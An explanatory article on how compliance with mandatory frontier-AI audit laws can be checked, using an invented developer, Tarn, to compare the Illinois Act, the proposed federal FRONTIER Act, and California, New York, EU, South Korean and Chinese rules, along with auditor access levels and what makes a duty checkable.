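# Verifying Compliance with Mandatory AI Audit Requirements

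## What it means to check an audit duty

An audit duty is a legal obligation on a company that develops artificial intelligence to have an independent party examine its conduct or its models. Lawmakers have begun to place such duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the first US state law to do so, which Illinois enacted in July 2026. A developer knows which tests it ran before a release and who could have copied its model, but hardly anyone outside the company does, so an auditor examines these matters and reports back.

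Somebody then has to be able to tell whether the audit was any good, and that is harder than it sounds.

### The parties and their duties

The developer trains the model and owes the audit duty. The auditor, usually a private firm or a nonprofit, examines the developer and writes a report. The regulator is the public authority that can read the report, ask questions and seek penalties. In Illinois, only the Attorney General can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

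These parties can divide the work in different ways. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and broke each audit into the same three steps of developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in all three. For the security of radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. An AI audit duty on the Illinois pattern is much closer to the radio-frequency arrangement. The regulator learns about the developer mostly from the auditor's report, so checking the duty largely means checking the auditor's work.

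The developer has two sets of duties. The first is to undergo the audit, which means hiring a qualified auditor, giving it the access it needs, and publishing or handing over the report. The second consists of the duties that the auditor examines. Many of these concern the frontier AI framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reported that twelve companies had published one by May 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to have a framework and to undergo a yearly audit.

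A developer can violate either layer while complying with the other. A developer that ignores its own framework still meets its audit duty if it hires a good auditor and receives a damning report, because audits are meant to expose such failures. One that hires no auditor breaks the law even if its safety practices are faultless.

### Three questions about one audit

Tarn is an invented developer. The law that covers it requires an audit report by 31 December each year. The auditor must have no financial stake in Tarn, must get access to everything reasonably necessary, and must conclude whether Tarn followed its framework. In that framework, Tarn promises that before releasing a model, it will test whether the model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon, and its head of safety will sign the results. Tarn also promises that no employee will be able to copy the model without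 a colleague's approval.

Has Tarn met its audit duty? That question contains three others:

- Did an eligible auditor carry out an audit on time?
- Was it the audit that the law requires?
- Is its conclusion right?

In the first year, the auditor, who owns no Tarn shares, signs a report on 10 December finding that Tarn complied. The auditor saw the published framework, a slide presentation and the public version of Tarn's chatbot. It also asked for the records of the biological tests, but Tarn's lawyers refused on security grounds. The auditor was eligible and finished on time, but did not carry out the audit that the law requires. Tarn may in fact have run every test and collected every signature, but the report lacks the evidence to support its finding, so the regulator cannot tell whether the finding is true.

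The next year Tarn hires a more stubborn auditor and gives it the access it requests. This auditor reads the test records and the signed results, interviews the staff who ran the tests, and watches an engineer working alone try and fail to copy the model. It too finds that Tarn complied. Nobody lied and the auditor did everything the law required, but the finding is wrong. Tarn's engineers had trained the model for another two weeks after the biological tests, and Tarn released that later version without testing it. Both versions had the same product name in the records.

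Whether Tarn met its audit duty in that second year is debatable. Its lawyers would say that it did, because the law required a proper audit and Tarn underwent one, and that the missing test breached the framework, not the audit duty. That seems the better reading, since no developer can guarantee that somebody else makes no mistakes. But the legislature required audits for their conclusions, and a regulator who checks only that a proper audit took place will overlook the missing test, which mattered most.

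The evidence gets harder to obtain further down the list. A clerk can check eligibility and timing using the contract, the ownership records and the date on the report. Checking whether Tarn underwent the required audit requires comparing the text of the law with the auditor's methods and a record of what Tarn handed over. Checking whether the auditor's conclusion is correct requires going back to Tarn and repeating part of the work, which auditors call re-performance, or waiting for later events to show whether it was correct.

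An auditor can also mistakenly give a clean report to a developer that broke the rules, or an adverse report to one that kept them. These errors correspond to the false negatives and false positives that *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes in tests of models, where testers fail to detect a dangerous capability or overestimate one. Much of the worry is about mistaken clean reports, because they reassure people. Homewood and colleagues warn of this false sense of security, but they also include the damage an inaccurate finding can do to a company's reputation.

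Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, so an accurate finding can also become misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when an assumption stops holding. It would have been very useful for Tarn's second auditor to state the assumption that the released model was the one Tarn had tested.

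### What counts as an audit

Writers on AI use the word "audit" loosely. Stein and colleagues use it to include exploratory tests and monitoring. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" for checks against a company's voluntary rules and associate "audit" with legal obligations, more formal procedures and greater confidence. The difference matters because a developer can commission respectable outside scrutiny that isn't the kind the law requires.

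In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a developer did what a stated rule or its own published framework required. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires independent compliance audits of certain online platforms and search engines. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Tarn's compliance auditor confirms that a second employee must approve any copying of the model, while an adequacy assessor asks whether that would stop a foreign intelligence service that has recruited two employees.

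The gap between the two can be very wide. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company whose only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could rigorously verify that claim without anyone learning more about how safe the system is. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to measure companies against outside standards as well. Many readers of a clean compliance report will assume that someone has done this. Financial auditors call this problem the expectations gap, the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what the auditor has agreed to examine.

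An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the research organisation Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute each tested the model, and Charnock and colleagues note that the testers had less than a week. An auditor can use such results as evidence. But if Tarn sent the regulator an evaluator's report in place of its audit, even an excellent report would not show whether the head of safety had signed anything.

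Conformity assessment comes from product regulation. It means checking a product against legal requirements, typically before it goes on sale. In Europe, the manufacturer often does this itself, but for riskier products the check involves a "notified body", an independent organisation that an EU member state has designated for the task. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives the example of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, under the EU AI Act. For these, the notified body examines the technical documentation, risk management and test results.

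In certification, an outside body confirms that an organisation or product meets a published standard and issues a certificate that the holder can show to customers. Anthropic is certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. Tarn could earn the same certificate without ever running a biological test, because the standard doesn't cover such tests.

In a government inspection, officials examine the evidence themselves instead of relying on a private report. Food regulators, for example, take random samples at points throughout the supply chain, as Brundage and colleagues describe. The company neither hires the inspector nor chooses the sample.

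### What there is to see inside a model

Some of Tarn's promises are about people and paperwork, and an auditor can check those much as a financial auditor would. Others are about the model, and how much of those an auditor can check depends on which parts of the model Tarn lets the auditor access.

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, the developer's computers run text through the model, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly to reduce them, repeating this an enormous number of times. The weights then stay fixed until somebody trains the model further, which engineers call fine-tuning when the aim is to adapt an existing model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model, so developers guard the weights closely.

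Activations are the temporary numbers a model computes while turning a particular input into an output. Unlike the weights, which are the same for every user, they differ with every request.

Output probabilities come at the end of that computation. A model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

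$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose somebody asks Tarn's model for something dangerous, and the reply can start with only three tokens: "Sorry", "It" and "Sure", with logits of 4, 3 and 1. The formula gives them probabilities of about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. In the usual setting, the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A tester who sees only the finished text will most likely read "Sorry", and will not learn from that one reply that "Sure" comes up about once in every thirty tries.

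Most outsiders reach a model through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. The auditor's program sends a prompt to the developer's servers, which run the model and return an answer. The weights stay on those servers, and the developer decides whether the answer includes only the text or also the probabilities.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

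The usual names for levels of access come from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the versions that later writers on AI have built on.

With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to the model and see only its outputs. With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some intermediate values, such as output probabilities or a portion of the activations. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the weights and all the activations, compute gradients (how the output would shift if any of those numbers changed slightly), and fine-tune the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) offers a way to rank these levels by how close they bring the auditor to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, leaving cost aside.

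Tarn can give an auditor white-box access without giving away its weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process it likes on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. Strictly speaking, they count this as a very light shade of grey-box access.

They also define a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. For a compliance audit, this may well matter more than anything inside the model, because prompting the model can't reveal who signed a release form. Charnock and colleagues also distinguish information about the model from access to it, and they add time as another element. Full white-box access for two days might be less useful than black-box access for a month.

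Definitions of black-box, grey-box and white-box access vary. Charnock and colleagues allow that a black-box tester may see the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before answering, while Brundage and colleagues treat that as grey-box access. Brundage and colleagues also include training data in white-box access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* typically leaves it out. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, departs furthest from common usage. It defines a grey-box investigator as one who has the logs, the prompts and the records of what the system did, but no access to the model's internals.

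If Tarn's contract promises its auditor "grey-box access", the two sides could sign it in good faith and expect quite different things. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit's results without knowing what access the auditor had. That requires a specific description, such as "output probabilities for the released model, no activations, four working days", rather than a label.

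## The laws that require AI audits

Illinois has enacted an audit law much like Tarn's invented one. It requires the largest AI developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit from 2028. A bill in Congress would replace it with a federal requirement and add an adequacy assessment for the biggest companies. California, New York, the European Union, South Korea and China also regulate frontier developers, but none has an audit requirement of this kind in force.

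### Illinois

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records a 52–5 vote on the Illinois bill in the Senate on 21 May 2026, a 110–0 vote in the House on 27 May, and final passage on 29 May. The governor signed it in July. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet impose any obligations.

The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Later training counts towards the computing total, so a developer that uses $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations on the original run and $2 \times 10^{25}$ on fine-tuning exceeds the threshold, with a total of $1.1 \times 10^{26}$. Because affiliates' revenue counts, the duty could apply to a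 small AI lab inside a large retail group.

The auditor examines "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10 of the Act. Under that section, the developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework covering ten topics, among them risk thresholds, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. But Section 10 contains other duties too, and the auditor has to check those as well:

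- The developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model.
- It must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The duty to report safety incidents sits in Section 15, so the audit reaches it only through whatever the framework promises about handling incidents.

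These requirements concern only catastrophic risk, which the Act defines narrowly. A risk qualifies only if the model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A developer could therefore get a clean audit even if its model rejected job applicants because of their race.

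The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started that week would have a framework to read but very little conduct to compare with it. A company that first qualifies later has 90 days to hire its auditor. The Act requires developers to "annually retain" an auditor, but it does not set a date by which the auditor must finish or define the period that each audit covers. Tarn's regulator could check the report against a deadline of 31 December, whereas an Illinois official could check that the developer hired an auditor each year but would need a court to interpret "annually" as setting a delivery date.

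The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed and empowered senior staff to carry out its duties;
- a list of the people who worked on the audit;
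- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people had;
- the methodology and the nature of the information that the auditor reviewed;
- the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

The item on methodology would have required Tarn's first auditor to write down how little Tarn had shown it. The item on internal controls goes a little beyond a plain compliance check, since the auditor has to assess how the company runs itself. But the auditor never has to decide whether the framework is good enough. The Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material", which leaves auditors a good deal of discretion.

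The auditor gives the report to the developer, not to the state. The developer then has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what it removed and why. Officials can request the report, but the developer may redact that copy too. No clause requires the developer to send officials an unredacted report, though the drafters evidently expected officials to receive some, because the Act exempts such reports from freedom-of-information requests. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

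A developer that fails to get the required audit faces a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. The same limits apply if it breaks its own framework or makes false statements. If a developer skipped its audits in 2028 and 2029, and a court treated each year as one violation, it would owe at most $4 million. For a company that just meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The Act sets no penalties for auditors.

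### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require an annual compliance audit for large developers and a continuing adequacy assessment for very large ones.

It grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which the two released soon after the Illinois bill passed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that under that draft, federally licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have checked compliance and assessed adequacy twice a year for every large frontier developer. The new bill separates these two tasks. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that the compliance auditor would have to show competence but would no longer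 need a licence. Only very large developers would need an IVO.

The bill classifies developers by their gross revenue and spending on AI development over the preceding 36 months, again counting affiliates. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the bill, estimates that roughly five companies reach these higher thresholds. Developers in both categories must also have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations, the same threshold as in Illinois.

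These tests don't cover the same companies as the Illinois ones. A research lab that earned $60 million over three years and spent $2 billion would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one. The reverse is true of a company that earns $600 million a year and has spent $700 million on AI over the three years.

#### The compliance audit

Much of the audit clause matches the Illinois wording, including the seven items in the report and the 30-day deadline for publishing it. But the federal auditor would check only whether the developer followed its framework. The audit would not cover the transparency reports or the ban on false statements, both of which an Illinois auditor has to examine.

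The federal version is stronger in two other respects. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks, making it harder for a developer to comply by promising very little. A developer that redacted its published audit report would also have to send the Under Secretary the full text.

#### The adequacy assessment

An IVO would judge whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

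This standard looks strange when put into numbers. Suppose a model has expected benefits worth $100 billion and a 9 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. On a simple expected-value reading, the developer passes because the expected loss of $90 billion is less than the expected benefits. The bill does not prescribe this calculation, so one IVO could reasonably give catastrophes more weight while another could reasonably decline to. Regulations under the bill would set minimum requirements for assessments, which might reduce this difference between IVOs.

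The procedure is much more specific than the standard. The IVO would report at least every six months and send its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold or delay unfavorable findings. Each report would have to state the period it covers, any limits on the IVO's work, the weaknesses it found and the corrections it recommends. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do in response. The IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. The developer would report to the Under Secretary within 30 days of first receiving the findings.

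If an IVO concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, for instance because the developer had materially changed the model, it would have to file a new report within seven days. Tarn's extra fortnight of training could require such a report if the IVO found out about it. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which amounts to re-performance. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

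#### Dates, penalties and prospects

If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 28 August to issue the main regulations. Existing large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire compliance auditors. The adequacy assessment has no fixed start date, because very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first licence going to an IVO with room for a client. Slow licensing would therefore delay these assessments.

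The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation, so a developer that hired its auditor 90 days late could owe up to $90 million. The US Attorney General could sue, as could state attorneys general who had opted in to receive reports. An IVO that failed in its duties could lose its licence, but the bill would protect it from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed.

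LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

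### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law that followed, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as the Illinois law. Large developers must publish and follow a framework, report serious incidents, and publish a transparency report with each new model. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and the transparency report must state how much outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, but a developer that used none would have to disclose that.

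Two California acts of 2026 cover AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) as expert in assessing AI risk, and AB 1405 sets rules for people and firms that audit AI. Neither requires developers to use an IVO or auditor. The acts could matter a lot if California later requires audits, because rules for auditors would already be in place.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires frontier developers to publish a framework and report incidents, but it does not require an independent audit. A separate bill, A11636 in the Assembly and S10373 in the Senate, would introduce third-party verification. Unless that bill becomes law, New York does not require frontier developers to be audited. New York City does require employers and employment agencies to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias.

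These laws follow a common pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies four measures that recur in American and foreign legislation on frontier models, including writing a safety framework, publishing it and assessing risks. Illinois requires all three and also requires an outside party to check them.

### The European Union

European law provides for three kinds of check, none of which is a yearly audit of a frontier developer by an independent firm. American commentators tend to conflate the three.

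*External evaluation.* The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with "systemic risk", but does not require an outsider to do it. The Act presumes that a model has this status if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to having independent outsiders evaluate these models, in addition to their own testing. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched properly for qualified evaluators and found none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused.

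The AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* for high-risk AI systems, which are systems used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A 2026 amendment moved the starting date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products. Most providers of systems for sensitive purposes will complete the assessment without a notified body. A frontier model does not need a conformity assessment merely because it is powerful, but a company that builds a hiring tool on top of the model would need one for the tool.

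*The Commission's own evaluations.* Since August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when a developer's documents leave compliance unclear, or to investigate systemic risks. These are government inspections with no fixed schedule, and the developer does not choose the evaluator. A developer that breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

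### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. They do this work themselves. Some provisions of the Act encourage outside certification, but the Act does not require an independent audit of a frontier developer.

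In China, a company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator. The state decides whether to accept the filing before the service goes public, and its decision doesn't depend on a private auditor's opinion. This gives officials more control than an Illinois regulator will have.

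### The main instruments compared

| Instrument | Who must act | What the check covers | Frequency and start | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Developers above $10^{26}$ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Compliance with Section 10, including the developer's framework | Yearly from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
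| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Compliance with the developer's framework | Yearly, starting within a year of enactment | $1 million per violation per day | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Whether safeguards are good enough | At least every six months, once IVOs have licences | $1 million per violation per day | Bill |
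| California SB 53 | Same thresholds as Illinois | No independent audit | None | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No independent audit | None | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | External tests of the model, with exceptions | For new models, not by calendar | None under the Code; AI Act fines may apply | In operation, voluntary |
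| EU conformity assessment | Providers of high-risk systems | Conformity with the AI Act's product rules | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Enacted; not yet applicable |
| EU Commission evaluation | AI Office | Compliance or systemic risk of a model | When the AI Office decides | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Power available since August 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers above $10^{26}$ operations | No independent audit; self-assessment of risk | Throughout the system's life | 30 million won | In force |

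### A developer under several regimes

Suppose that by 2028 Tarn earns $800 million a year, has spent $3 billion on AI over three years, sells its model in Illinois, California, New York and Europe, and has signed the EU Code. If no federal law is in place, it must undergo one compliance audit, in Illinois. It also publishes a framework for all three states and lets outside evaluators test its new models for Europe. The same firm could do the Illinois audit and the European tests, and use some of the same evidence for both. But test results alone would not meet the Illinois requirement, because they include neither a finding on substantial compliance nor an assessment of internal controls.

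Section 17 of the Illinois Act offers a way to avoid duplicate work, but only where the other rules are federal, so European rules can't qualify however strict they are. The state's emergency management agency is to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet three conditions. They must be substantially equivalent to the Illinois rules, or stricter, on reporting safety incidents. They must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. They must also require independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting", on terms at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

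A developer then declares that it will follow the designated rules, and Illinois treats it as compliant to the extent that it follows them. If Tarn made such a declaration and missed its federal audit, it would also have violated the Illinois Act.

The FRONTIER Act would probably qualify on incident reporting. It sets the same 72-hour deadline as Illinois, and it counts any theft of model weights as an incident, whereas Illinois counts a theft only if it leads to death or injury. The audit condition is harder to meet, because a federal compliance auditor would examine incident reporting only as far as the developer's framework dealt with it, and would not check the transparency reports at all. An official could reasonably refuse to call that equivalent. Tarn's lawyers would reply that the Illinois audit doesn't cover the incident-reporting section either, and that the word "substantially"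 must allow some differences. Their argument is stronger on incident reports, but the lack of any check on transparency reports is a real gap.

The question may never come up, because the bill would also override state law. Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning third-party audits, transparency or incident reports about catastrophic risk. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Illinois might argue that a duty already on its books is not "new". That argument looks weak because the bill would bar states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, but a court would have to settle it.

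If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the Illinois audit duty would become unenforceable before it began, and Tarn would have to hire a federal compliance auditor by 1 March 2028, two months later than Illinois would have required. The company with $600 million in annual revenue and $700 million in AI spending would no longer have to undergo an audit anywhere in the United States, because Section 9 protects AI developers of every size from state audit duties and this company has spent too little to owe the federal one.

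## What makes a requirement checkable

Tarn promised that no employee could copy its model without a colleague's approval, and its second auditor determined whether this was true by watching an engineer try. Tarn also promised to test each model for biological risk before release. The same auditor reached the wrong conclusion about whether Tarn had kept that promise, partly because the promise did not specify which version of the model Tarn had to test.

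A checkable requirement has a stated object, obtainable evidence and a decision rule on which competent auditors would agree. The object is what the requirement applies to, such as a document, a decision or one version of a model. Evidence is obtainable if it exists and the auditor can access it. The decision rule determines which verdict the evidence supports.

Tarn's copying promise has all of these. The object is the model's weights, the evidence is the access controls and the engineer's attempt, and the decision rule is that one successful solo copy breaks the promise. The biological promise has an unclear object, because "a model" could mean the version Tarn tested or the version it released. It also lacks a decision rule, because it doesn't define a test. One auditor might accept a fifty-question quiz, while another insists on a trial with human novices.

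Checkability is a property of the sentence that imposes a duty, whereas Verma and colleagues use "auditability" for a property of an AI system and the records around it. In practice, each depends on the other. An auditor can't obtain evidence that nobody recorded, and Verma and colleagues report that developers often treat documentation as optional because they work quickly and on several projects at once. A well-drafted duty therefore often includes keeping the records that would prove compliance.

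### Publication duties

Duties to publish something are usually the easiest to check. The Illinois General Assembly requires a transparency report with seven basic items, including the model's release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. Anyone with a web browser can check whether they are there. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. These summaries must be machine-readable, but the Act doesn't name a format. A plain text file would probably do, though a table with one field for each test would make it much easier to compare developers.

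It is harder to tell when a modified model needs a new report. The Act requires one only if the modification is substantial, and it leaves each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. Whether Tarn's extra two weeks of training called for a new report could therefore depend on what Tarn wrote in its own framework.

The European Union has gone further in standardising what developers publish. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025 and describes as a "common minimal baseline" (*Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, 2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers describe their public and private datasets and, for material scraped from the internet, name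 their crawlers and give the collection period.

One field contains a numerical rule. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that a developer must list the top 10 per cent of the domain names it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. PYMNTS, a trade news outlet, gives a figure of 5 per cent for small and medium-sized companies. A large developer that scraped 400,000 domains must therefore list 40,000. A reader can count the names on the list, but needs the crawl records to check that these are the domains from which the developer took the most content.

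Most of the template asks for prose instead, and the answers vary a lot. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) split the template into 242 questions in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. For instance, the field for the developer's name and contact details became two questions, one for each. An evaluator scored each answer as sufficient (1), partially sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and gave the more important questions more weight. The scores fed into two overall marks, one for transparency and one for how useful the summary would be to someone trying to enforce their rights.

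By January 2026, only five documents had been found for scoring, and none came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. A file Microsoft published with its Phi-4 model scored 33 and 25 per cent respectively. When asked about its use of public data, Microsoft had answered that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The low scores don't establish a breach, because Microsoft had not labelled the file as its legal summary.

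The exercise suggests that a vague duty can be broken down a long way into small questions, but it doesn't show that two auditors would agree on the answers. One evaluator scored each summary, and the other then went through the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but this would be much better evidence of agreement if they had scored the summaries separately before comparing. Blankvoort and colleagues found the template's narrative fields hard to assess consistently and wanted more structure. They also worked from the published documents, not the training data, so a summary with a perfect score could still omit a dataset.

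### Process duties

A process duty requires a developer to follow a certain process, usually the one its own framework describes. The Illinois framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten topics. An auditor can easily confirm that all ten are there, but how easily the auditor can check whether the developer followed the framework depends on how the developer worded it.

The EU's Code of Practice does more to ensure that evidence exists. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers that sign to give the AI Office a report on each model, including all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks and how they ran and scored the tests. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples are enough to show what a test looked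 like, but far too few to confirm a score. Developers must also track the key decisions in their risk assessment and keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

The Code is much less definite about how good the evaluations have to be. They must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. They must also use methods "appropriate" for the model and the risk, and the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. These definitions don't help an auditor much in deciding which tests are good enough. Two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a method that led the field in 2026 still does in 2028.

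Another definition in the same glossary is easier to check. Developers must protect their models against outside attackers who don't work for a state. The Code describes these attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million, good infrastructure and no existing access to the company. A security tester could assemble a team of about that strength to test a developer's defences. Auditors would still need to use judgement, but they would be assessing the same attack.

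### Outcome duties

An outcome duty requires the developer to bring about a result, such as keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The public cares most about these results, but they are the hardest thing to check. Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe by inspecting a model, and the fact that none has happened is weak evidence that the risk is low. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, an auditor who waited a year would see no disaster 99 times out of 100.

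The Code deals with this by requiring developers to define the acceptable level in advance. For each major risk, a developer must set measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier above any the model has reached. The developer may release the model only if it determines, using those tiers and a safety margin, that the risks are acceptable. Suppose Tarn's framework required extra safeguards once a model answered 60 per cent of a given set of virology questions correctly. A model that scored 64 per cent would need them, and an auditor could check the score and the safeguards without having to make any judgement about virology.

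Developers still decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that fixing the criteria beforehand stops developers from relaxing their standards when a release is at stake. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) adds that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will take. These are good reasons to have tiers, but they don't show that Tarn's 60 per cent was the right number.

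Parts of the Code's outcome duty remain a matter of opinion. The safety margin only has to be "appropriate", and a developer may express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate". The drafters also decided against key performance indicators, and the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states that none should be expected in the final text. An auditor can therefore check whether Tarn exceeded its own limit, but has to argue about what the limit should be. The FRONTIER Act would leave the question of what the limit should be to a separate assessor.

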